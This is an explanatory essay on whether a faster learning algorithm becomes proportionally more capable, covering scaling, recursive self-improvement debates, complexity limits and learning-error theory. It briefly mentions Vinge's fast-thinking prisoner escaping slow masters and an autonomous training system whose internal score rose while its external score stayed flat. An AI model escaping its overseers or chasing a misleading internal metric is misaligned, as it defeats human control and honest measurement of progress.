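# Does speeding up a fixed learning algorithm proportionally raise its capability on other tasks?

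## What it means to speed up a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm is a procedure that adjusts a computer program using examples or experience, so that nobody has to write out the program's behaviour by hand. Almost all current AI systems are made this way. Engineers can often make a learning algorithm run faster without changing its rules, by using faster chips, more chips or more efficient code. The effect on the resulting system's abilities is not obvious. The simplest view is that ten times the speed brings ten times the ability on any task. How speed affects ability bears on whether AI could rapidly and repeatedly improve itself.

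Suppose a program trains a neural network to predict the moves of strong chess players. The network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each training step, the program takes a batch of positions from an archive of recorded games and computes the probability that the network gives to every legal move. It then calculates the loss, which measures prediction error. The loss for a single position is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the move the player made, and the program averages this over the batch. A position's loss is 0 if the network gave that move a probability of 1, and about 2.3 if it gave it a probability of 0.1. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss and takes the next batch.

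The parameters no longer change after training ends. Running the model, called inference, means giving it a new position and computing its answer. Training and inference both use compute, the amount of calculation measured in arithmetic operations.

Suppose the engineers now make the training program ten times faster without changing its rules, so that a run that took ten days takes one. The program performs the same operations on the same games in the same order. It therefore uses the same compute and, apart from rounding differences, produces the same network, which plays no better than before. Any gain in ability has to come from how people use the nine days saved.

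How the engineers made training ten times faster also matters. Training steps must run one after another because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Within a step, chips can do much of the work at the same time by handling different positions. Chips that are ten times faster shorten every step, but using ten times as many chips helps only as far as the batch can be divided among them, and the chips must exchange results before the next step starts. More efficient code also helps only up to a limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of kernels, the small routines that carry out a chip's basic arithmetic. If these already run at 50% efficiency, rewriting them can at most double their speed.

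### Four uses of the same speed-up

The simplest way to use a speedup is to train the same model in less time, which leaves its ability unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers achieved this by changing the algorithms rather than running a fixed one faster, but in either case, training a model to GPT-2's level faster doesn't make it more capable. A speedup can help indirectly, because engineers who can train their chess network in a day can try ten different settings in the time one used to take, and may find better rules that way. If they adopt those rules, they are no longer running a fixed algorithm.

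They might instead keep the rules and the ten days fixed and use ten times the compute. For a network of this kind, compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples processed, so the engineers could have ten times the parameters, ten times the examples, or about 3.2 times as many of each. Fitted formulas known as scaling laws describe how the loss falls as these quantities rise. However, the archive has not grown, so once the program has gone through every recorded game, more training on it means repeating games.

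Speeding up a learner doesn't always speed up its supply of new data. If the chess program learns by playing against itself, its games also arrive ten times faster. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) argues more generally that when an agent and its environment speed up at the same rate, their interaction changes only in pace. A program that learns from games between people gets no more new games per day than before, because the people don't play any faster.

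The speed-up can also be used to give the finished model more computation for each problem. A chess program that runs ten times as fast can examine more continuations in the time it has for a move, and a language model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The model's parameters, and so what it learned in training, stay fixed. *Can Intelligence Explode?* describes this as a trade-off for an agent whose surroundings have slowed down, in which its decisions become better reasoned but less informed. A faster training program speeds up the use of the model only if the same chips or routines do both jobs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore distinguishes training compute, for creating models, from inference compute, for running them, and adds experimental compute, for the trial runs researchers use to look for better methods.

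Finally, if the model costs a tenth as much to run, its owners can run ten copies for the same money. Ten copies of the chess network can play ten games at once, but none of them plays better than the original. When work divides into independent pieces, ten copies can produce ten times the output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its argument on totals of this sort. It estimates that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, and expects much faster technological progress once the AI total rivals the human one.

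Research is harder to divide up than chess games are. Tadepalli accounts for duplicated effort by making the pace of progress proportional to research output raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, ten times the output would make progress about 3.2 times as fast. It is also unclear whether having more researchers can make up for lower ability. A model that counts only total effort implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and therefore treats efficiency (how much research a unit of compute yields on tasks that AI can already do) separately from capability (the share of tasks that AI can do).

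### The choice of scale

A claim that ability rises in proportion to speed needs a unit of ability, and there is no agreed unit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, remarks that even people who accept intelligence as a real and important thing disagree about what it is. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes as a quibble that exponential growth in intelligence is merely linear on a logarithmic scale. The same system that scores 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in successive years scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

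Time saved is easy to measure because it has a natural zero and a natural unit. A run cut from ten days to one is ten times faster. Error rates are harder to compare this way. Suppose the longer training cuts the share of moves that the chess network predicts wrongly from 10% to 5%. Its errors have halved, which sounds like a doubling of skill, but its correct predictions have risen only from 90% to 95%, an increase of less than 6%.

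Whether capability appears to rise in proportion to compute can depend on the scale used to measure it, as game ratings show. Under the Elo system used in chess, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction, and "twice the rating" has no meaning. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute raised the chess network's rating by 400 points. On the rating scale, this would look like steeply diminishing returns, since each further 400 points requires ten times as much compute. But each 400-point gain also multiplies the expected ratio of game points won to game points lost against a fixed opponent by ten, so that ratio would rise in exact proportion to compute.

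For models that do office work or programming, a common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, usually sets the rate at 50%, and Tadepalli cites its finding that the horizon of leading models on software and research tasks has doubled every four to seven months. Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to call one horizon ten times longer than another. How much more work a model can do with a longer horizon depends on how many long tasks there are. Tadepalli assumes that the share of tasks longer than a given length falls as a power of that length. If the share were inversely proportional to length, and a model could not do 10% of tasks, a tenfold longer horizon would cut that to 1%, while the share it could do would grow by a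 tenth, from 90% to 99%.

Improvements in a learning algorithm can be measured in compute instead of ability. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a tenfold improvement means reaching that level with a tenth of the compute. This measures the compute saved in reaching an old level, but doesn't show how much more capable a new model would be if it were trained with the savings. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes that step with an additional assumption. If intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises, then explosive growth in the quality of algorithms would also mean explosive growth in intelligence.

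### The trained model and the learner

The phrase "other tasks" is also ambiguous, because it can mean tasks the trained network could perform or tasks the training program could be used to learn. The trained chess network cannot play Go, since its inputs describe a chessboard and its parameters encode what it learned from chess, and faster training code does not change that. But engineers can redefine the board and the moves, supply an archive of Go games and train a new network with the same program. The faster code will speed up that run just as it did the chess run, and it will do the same for any task with suitable data and a similar calculation.

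The distinction is easier to miss with language models, because people use a single trained model for many purposes. Such a model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, and its users then ask it to translate, write programs or check accounts. When training on one task improves performance on another, researchers call it transfer. Ten times more training on text might help a great deal with programming and hardly at all with accounts, and the speed of the training program does not determine how much each improves. Training the learner afresh on accounts instead requires data about accounts and another training run.

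Walsh argued that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. He also made a related distinction between the intelligence to do a task and the capability to improve one's intelligence at it. He pointed out that networks had become much better at recognising speech without this leading to any improvement in deep learning itself, and that people had made all the improvements to the algorithms.

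Ord lists cases in which AI has helped to build AI: finding better optimisation algorithms for training networks, designing a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helping to write the code for new systems. Improving a learning algorithm is now a task that a trained model may do well or badly. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help to find better algorithms from the "broad" ones that affect economic output, though they concede that this clean separation is a strong simplification. A model could improve quickly at tuning training programs while improving slowly at most other work.

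### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The best-known argument about machines that improve machines comes from the statistician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

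The process behind the argument is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more in turn. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising the term from 2001 onwards, and note that people use it inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, others only to one that has fully automated that improvement. Ord uses it very inclusively, even for cases in which people still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. In that sense it has already begun, and people disagree about how strong it is. Self-sustaining acceleration is a more demanding idea. It means that AI progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham and colleagues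 object that it might not if new ideas become harder to find or if some input becomes a bottleneck.

Much in Good's argument depends on what "better" means. An AI system that makes its successor's training more efficient may only deliver that successor sooner. If it makes the successor more capable, the next round starts from a higher level of ability. Ord lists these as different feedback loops, and observes that some recent economic models of an intelligence explosion are really models of an efficiency explosion, in which the amount of AI labour grows rapidly while each worker's intelligence stays the same. Good's conclusion requires each round of improvement to contribute enough to the next, though a tenfold speed-up need not yield a tenfold gain in ability. A speed-up that goes entirely into copies or earlier delivery contributes only if more or faster labour of the existing quality can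 find the next improvement.

Good did not think that speed would be enough. He expected computers to have a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine, one beyond any human being, would have to be "ultraparallel", because the brain does so much of its work in parallel. But he also thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human attainments, the machine could be ultraintelligent at double the cost. He offered no measurement to support that figure, so it amounts to a guess.

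## Arguments over whether a faster mind is a smarter one

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a well-known illustration of Good's doubt that speed would be enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being held prisoner in their own homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get free within some years of such thinking. He called this fast-thinking form of superintelligence "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that surpasses ours in more than speed. He could not say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he thought the difference would be profound.

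Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in less than nine hours. He plainly expected the answer to be no, though he added that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. A slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits this qualification. In that version, he also wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

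Speed helps Vinge's prisoner a great deal, because the prisoner already has the abilities needed to escape and lacks only time, but it does little for the dog, which lacks abilities rather than time.

### Teaching a dog chess

Walsh adapted the dog example, arguing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He was answering the claim that machines would overtake people because silicon's speed advantage over the brain was doubling every two years or so. He argued that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, and that it is not clear a higher clock speed can replace them. He granted that faster computers had helped AI, since recent gains in recognising speech and images had come largely from bigger data sets and deeper networks, which both needed more processing power. This weakens his point about the dog, because it makes computing power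 one of the causes of the gains.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has done the experiment. He argues that a dog might learn to play a decent game if it had thousands of years of training, because its brain is a neural network very similar to ours. As evidence, he cites animals that have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic, people with learning disabilities who have mastered complex behaviour through longer or different teaching, and reports of near-normal abilities in people who lack most of their brain. The human cases are weak evidence about dogs, since everyone in them had a human brain, however damaged. According to Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead uses animals that fall short of human abilities even after intense training as examples of a difference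 in the quality of minds. Yampolskiy concedes that his argument remains speculation until someone can test an accurately simulated dog.

His other replies concern tasks with a time limit. An Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech, but a sped-up one could do it, so speed does bring a new ability here. Suppose a program needs five seconds of computing for each second of speech. It can transcribe a recording, but it falls further behind a live speaker the longer they talk. A fivefold speed-up lets it keep pace. Another fivefold speed-up adds nothing unless someone writes a more demanding program to use the spare time.

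Yampolskiy also notes that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would score higher. Suppose a candidate can solve 30 of a test's 40 questions but has time for only 20 of them. Thinking faster could raise the score to 30, but no higher.

### What more steps can do for a learner

A dog is a poor stand-in for a learning algorithm because evolution has already fixed the layout of its brain. It can learn commands and routes, but only within the limits of that design. The program that learns to predict chess moves starts with random parameters, and its first predictions are worthless. After many training steps, it predicts the moves of strong players well, even though its learning rules have not changed. If a faster version completes more steps in the same ten days, it can acquire skills that the slower version would not yet have. Walsh's claim that speed alone does not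 bring increased intelligence is therefore too strong for a learner that is still improving and has something left to learn from.

This does not help a model that has finished training, since running it faster is much like speeding up the dog. It also does not mean that a learner can improve forever. Walsh observes that machine-learning algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task that no amount of tuning seems to raise. Engineers can often raise it by training a larger network under the same rules, but that is more like giving the dog a bigger brain than speeding it up.

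A learner also needs something to learn from. Yampolskiy gives his dog a teacher, while Vinge's only lives for a thousand years. If the teacher works at human speed and gives one lesson a day, a dog that thinks a million times faster will wait more than 2,700 years of its own time between lessons. Sotala stresses that someone who practices without feedback may only repeat the same mistakes. He reproduces a list of professions that includes chess masters and weather forecasters among those where experience leads to good performance, and stockbrokers and parole officers among those where it does not. Weather forecasters learn quickly whether they were right. More practice at chess would not supply the feedback that a parole officer lacks, so even a large improvement at chess need not make someone a better parole officer.

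Walsh also claims that doing a task well differs from being able to improve at it. Extra training steps don't answer this claim, because they change the chess program's parameters but not its learning rules. Walsh cites human experience in support. People find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general, he argues, and raising one's IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a century ago. Yampolskiy responds that a superintelligent system would by definition surpass people in every field, including AI research, and so would improve its successor if improvement were possible. But this response assumes that superintelligence will arrive, which is the point in dispute, and Yampolskiy concedes that this objection is probably Walsh's strongest.

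### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Walsh aimed this objection at the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers wrote that if people produced a human-level AI by machine learning, they would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and get something better. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that human-level AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, unless something like a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

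The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a version of it, in which, within a certain class of systems, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that these can design. The thesis relates a designer's intelligence to that of its designs and does not involve speed. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a mind that becomes faster without any other relevant change does not become more intelligent. On that definition, a higher score on a timed test would not by itself show greater intelligence. Walsh and Yampolskiy therefore disagree partly over what "intelligence" means.

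Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are AI systems running on the latest processors. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. The designers need not become any more intelligent. Either explosion could happen without the other, but Chalmers thinks they would work particularly well together. He imagines a series of machines, each of which takes two years of its own time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, just under four years later, the newest machine would be 1,024 times as fast as the first and about 2.6 times as intelligent.

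Chalmers acknowledges that the laws of physics would stop such a series somewhere, but his example shows that an explosion does not need intelligence to rise in proportion to speed. A small gain in each generation is enough if the generations keep getting shorter. They get shorter only if the designers' thinking takes up nearly all of the time in each generation, which the example assumes without argument.

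Sotala summarises Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than humans. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Sotala connects quality with how well a mind learns, from as few observations as possible, which actions will serve its goals. This suggests a way, in principle, to distinguish quality from speed. If two minds have the same observations and as much time as they want, and one still predicts better, they differ in quality.

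These arguments assume that minds can be ranked on one scale, as Chalmers does for simplicity. The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects that assumption in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He notes that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, yet is dim in other ways. If Kelly is right, improving one kind of thinking does not necessarily improve the others.

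### Returns on hardware and on thinking

Yudkowsky treats the intelligence explosion as a problem of returns on investment. An AI system could work on obtaining more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, any of which might increase the work it can do next. He compares this, for illustration only, with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The Chicago reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down.

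Yudkowsky's evidence that returns on thinking are high comes mostly from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, since evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. Because the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, our ancestors' brains should have shrunk if better algorithms had only let them do the same thinking with fewer neurons. Their brains grew, so he infers that better algorithms made additional neurons more worthwhile, and he concludes that greater intelligence did not require exponential increases in hardware. He admits that the evolutionary record shows very little about how much a larger brain would gain with its algorithms held constant, which is the relevant case for a fixed learning algorithm.

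Yudkowsky expects less from speed. He remarks that the dominant species is not the one with the fastest neurons, and he doubts that faster hardware will be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. But some steps have to come one after another, and speed can help with these in a way that adding more minds or processors can't. A human neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve only about a hundred successive steps. A processor from 2013 could run about 10^14 successive operations in a day. Yudkowsky argues that science also depends on such sequences, since discoveries build on earlier ones and an extra decade seems to be worth more than extra scientists.

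He illustrates the limits of adding more minds with a 1999 internet chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on each move. The team lost even though it played far better than its strongest members could have alone. Kasparov was reading the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence, as Yudkowsky notes. Copies of an AI system could also share what they know more completely than people can, so the team's defeat is weak evidence about how well many copies would work together.

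### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Kelly objects that all of this overrates thought. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no one could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. The experiments take days, months or years because cell metabolism is slow. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Simulation helps only partly, because a model runs faster than the real system by leaving something out, and researchers still have to check it against the real system, which runs at its usual speed.

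Kelly expects AI to speed up science significantly, with simulations picking out the most promising experiments and AI systems asking questions that no person would. But he rejects the idea that discovery will be instant. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the time spent on research goes to thinking.

Yudkowsky argues that the benefit of faster thinking varies by field. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, he writes, because they would still have to wait for telescopes, whereas pure mathematics is limited almost entirely by thought. He places most research nearer to mathematics because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the constraint, their owners would run them around the clock, as astronomers and particle physicists do. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because cells in a dish keep growing overnight and the staff may be waiting for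 them.

He also expects a rational organisation to put its money into whatever is slowest, so instruments would improve once thinking was no longer the constraint. He concedes that instruments take longer to build than software takes to rewrite. Finally, he argues that a fast thinker could extract far more from data that people have already gathered. His example was predicting the shapes of proteins, after which he expected molecular nanotechnology to follow very soon. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since predicted structures for most known proteins, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining by experiment.

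Kelly extends his objection to AI, arguing that inventing better minds will also take experiments, data, and trial and error. AI research differs from cell biology, though, because many of its experiments are computations, which faster training also shortens. A researcher who only thinks ten times faster would still have to wait for the experiments to finish, and how long researchers actually wait has to be measured.

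### How large each gain would be

Even some who expect an intelligence explosion do not claim that ability rises in proportion to computing power. When Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress in AI, Kurzweil replied that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of algorithms. Ability would then rise at a steady rate only because the inputs were growing exponentially. In the most pessimistic of Yudkowsky's scenarios, the return on work w is log(w), so each tenfold increase in work adds the same amount.

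Diminishing returns from one generation to the next are a related difficulty. Walsh points out that if each improvement is half the size of the one before, a system could improve itself infinitely often and never more than double its intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that diminishing gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... That is correct, but the growth would be too slow to call an explosion. A system that followed this series would need more than 12,000 generations to reach ten times its starting level.

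The computer scientist Drew McDermott made the same point as Walsh in objecting to Chalmers's argument. Chalmers replied in a second paper titled *The Singularity* that his definitions rule out such cases because they require every generation to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount. This repairs the argument's logic but leaves open whether real systems would meet the requirement.

If each gain leads to a further gain k times as large, small differences in k can greatly change the total. When k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain. The multiple is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. At 1.01 the total grows without limit. Neither a thought experiment about a dog nor the fossil record is precise enough to show whether k is 0.99 or 1.01. Yudkowsky thinks it possible that adding vastly more computing power to an unchanged AI design could push k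 past 1, much as adding more uranium did in the Chicago reactor, but he sees very little way to quantify how likely that is.

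## What mathematics says more computation can buy

For some problems, we can calculate how much a speed-up helps without testing any mind or machine. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, describes how the number of steps a program needs grows with the size of the problem, written n, such as the number of names to sort or cities on a delivery route. From the formula for the number of steps, we can work out the largest problem a faster computer can finish in the same time.

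### How problem size limits the gain

Suppose a program can just finish a problem of size n in an hour, and its computer then becomes a million times faster. If the number of steps is proportional to n, the program can now handle a problem a million times larger in an hour. If the steps grow with n², the problem can be only 1,000 times larger, because 1,000² is a million. If they grow with n³, it can be 100 times larger. If the steps double each time n rises by one, the problem can be only about 20 units larger, because 2^20 is just over a million, so a limit of 50 becomes 70 and a limit of 1,000 becomes 1,020. A tenfold speed-up would multiply the limit by 10, 3.2 and 2.2 in the first three cases and add about 3 units in the fourth, so the gain is proportional to the speed-up only in the first case.

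Looking ahead in chess is a problem of the last kind. If each position offers about 30 legal moves, looking one move further multiplies the number of positions by 30. A program that examined every sequence of moves would see only about four moves further with a million-fold speed-up, counting each side's moves separately. Programmers gained more by changing the search to skip sequences that cannot affect the choice of move, which can at best double the depth a program reaches in the same time.

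For some problems, the work grows even faster. A program that tries every ordering of the cities on a route does about 20 times as much work for 20 cities as for 19. If computers doubled in speed every year, it would take more than four years before the program could handle 20 cities in the time it used to need for 19, and nearly seven years to go from 99 cities to 100. Walsh uses such cases to argue that even exponential improvement in computers is not enough for some problems.

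He adds that no speed-up makes an undecidable problem decidable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. A program that rewrites itself is still a program, so self-improvement does not help. Turing's proof rules out only a method that works in every case, and for many individual programs the answer is easy to find.

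The technology writer Ramez Naam applied this kind of reasoning to AI. He argued that if designing intelligence is an n² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from the square root of 2, which is about 1.41, or 71% of 2. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and replies that the AI could simply copy itself, producing a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. He also objects that Naam holds the amount of computation fixed, although an AI system could obtain more.

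Gwern replies more broadly that results about difficulty usually concern the worst case, while most real problems are easier. The best known guarantee for finding the shortest route through n cities is a running time that roughly doubles with every added city. At that rate a million-fold speed-up would add about 20 cities, yet people have found the shortest route for a case with 85,900. This reply holds for many practical problems, but it fails where someone has made the typical case hard on purpose, as the designers of encryption try to do, though Gwern points out that spies often get around encryption by stealing the keys.

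Gwern also argues that an approximate answer is often good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Walsh concedes that much of AI consists of such shortcuts, but he notes that some problems are hard even to approximate. Gwern adds that the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous amounts of computation. Approximation can therefore make hard problems manageable, but a program that already has a good answer may gain very little from running faster.

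Finally, Gwern argues that small advantages can compound. In 2016, the chess program Komodo had a rating of about 3,358. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2,882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that meant winning 94% of games, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. This calculation ignores draws, but the general point is sound. However, it does not establish how much computation it takes to gain an advantage.

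These replies defeat the claim that complexity must keep AI systems close to human ability. They don't support the idea that capability rises in proportion to computation, and Gwern does not claim that they do. He accepts that brains show diminishing returns, noting that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem correspondingly good at catching mice. He concludes that little can be inferred from complexity theory alone about how capable an AI system could become, because that also depends on how efficiently it learns from data and what resources it can reach.

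### What speed can remove from a learner's error

A learning program has to guess a general rule from a limited number of examples, so it can still be wrong when it has all the time it needs. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare a trained model with the best possible predictor. Even that predictor would make mistakes, since nobody can foresee every move that a chess player will make. They call the difference between the two the excess error and split it into three parts:

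excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

In the chess network, approximation error arises because no setting of the parameters matches the best possible predictor. Estimation error arises because the archive is only a sample of the games people might play, so the parameters that fit it best are not quite the best ones for new games. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it reaches the parameters that fit the archive best.

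If the network and the archive stay the same, a faster program can reduce only the optimisation error. The other two parts would remain even if the program found the best-fitting parameters instantly. Training a larger network lowers the approximation error, and training on more games lowers the estimation error.

The table below compares these uses of a tenfold speed-up, using invented numbers. It assumes that doubling the network's size halves the approximation error, and that the estimation error is proportional to the square root of the ratio of parameters to games, which is the simplest bound that Bottou and Bousquet give.

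| Use of the speed-up | Approximation | Estimation | Optimisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Same network and games, trained to the best fit | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Network twice as large, same games, trained to the best fit | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Same network, ten times as many games | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Training the network until it fits the archive as well as it can removes a sixth of the excess error, and a million-fold speed-up would remove no more. Training on ten times as many games removes about a third, if that many games are available. The larger network does slightly worse than the original because it has more parameters to estimate from the same archive. That result depends on the assumed formula, which Bottou and Bousquet describe as pessimistic in many important cases. Very large networks often predict well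 even when they have more parameters than examples, so a larger network can be a good use of extra computation.

Whether speed helps therefore depends on which runs out first, computing time or examples. Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem small-scale if the number of examples limits it and large-scale if computing time does. Speeding up the program helps with a large-scale problem, but a large enough speed-up turns it into a small-scale one unless the supply of examples also grows. Experiments with language models have measured how soon repeated data stops helping.

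Their analysis includes a case in which extra time can bring proportional gains. For models whose output is a weighted sum of features, trained on one randomly chosen example at a time, the training time needed is at most inversely proportional to the estimation and optimisation error that remains. If actual training followed this bound and new examples kept arriving, ten times as many steps would cut those two parts of the error from 0.40 to 0.04, and the total in the example would fall from 0.60 to 0.24. A further tenfold increase would reduce the total only to about 0.20, because the approximation error would not change. The proof shows that proportional gains are possible, but it does not show that they are usual, because neural networks do not meet its conditions.

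Bottou and Bousquet also found that the methods that were worst at fitting the training examples were the best at predicting new ones when time was limited. These methods fit each example less exactly but can process more examples in the same time. So the method that fits the archive fastest may not be the one that learns to play well fastest.

### Whether an AI system can gather its own data

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) uses a similar separation to argue against a rapid intelligence explosion. He starts from Bostrom's model, in which the rate of growth in intelligence equals the effort put into improvement divided by "recalcitrance", the resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly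 and there is no explosion.

Benthall studies recalcitrance by examining prediction, which he considers a necessary part of intelligence. He models a predictor that follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new data. Such a system could improve in four ways. It could compute the formula more accurately, but only until the result is exact. It could compute it faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with a better prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any data, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without data. Or it could obtain better data, for which Benthall knows of no upper limit. He concludes that a system trying to improve its predictions would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that both depend on its surroundings as well as its intelligence.

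The first two limits don't show how much improvement is possible before a system reaches them. Exact calculation with Bayes' rule is infeasible for most realistic problems, so a system might improve its approximations for a long time before they became exact. The third limit holds for an idealised predictor whose prior never changes, but engineers who design a new network can use what they learned from earlier ones, which in effect gives the new network a prior based on data.

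The argument then rests on data. Benthall writes that collecting data is not something a system can do "purely autonomously", because it has to interact with whatever it is studying. This is true in a strict sense, since nobody can learn the temperature of a room without some contact with it. But a program with access to the internet, a camera or laboratory equipment can make its own observations, so a person does not have to collect the data.

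A system that studies AI training can collect data by running programs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes A-Evolve-Training, which handled the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters. Over several weeks, without human intervention, it proposed changes to the data and the training method, tested them, and used the results to select which to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

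The system was independent only in a narrow sense, because people had chosen its objective and the range of changes it could try. It also relied on outside feedback. At one point its internal score kept reaching record highs while its external score stayed flat, and it changed its search to stop relying on the internal score. Benthall is therefore right that improvement needs information from outside, but wrong if he means that people must supply it. He lists the recalcitrance of data collection as unknown, and it may be low where the experiments are computations.

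### No free lunch across all tasks

The calculations so far concern a single task. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, concern all the tasks a learner might face. One of them, as stated in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), is that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all problems with two possible answers.

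Suppose each of four chess positions is either winning or not, and a learner is told the answers for three of them. There are 16 possible lists of four answers. Exactly two agree with the three known answers, one in which the fourth position is winning and one in which it is not. If every list is equally likely, any prediction about the fourth position is right half the time. Speeding up the learner would produce the same guess sooner, without making it more likely to be right.

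Similar theorems apply to programs that search for the best solution to a problem. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the example of two programs looking for a high point on a landscape. Averaged over all possible landscapes, the one that always steps downhill does as well as the one that always steps uphill. A speed-up therefore cannot raise a learner's average performance over all possible tasks, and any program that does well on one set of tasks must do correspondingly badly on the rest.

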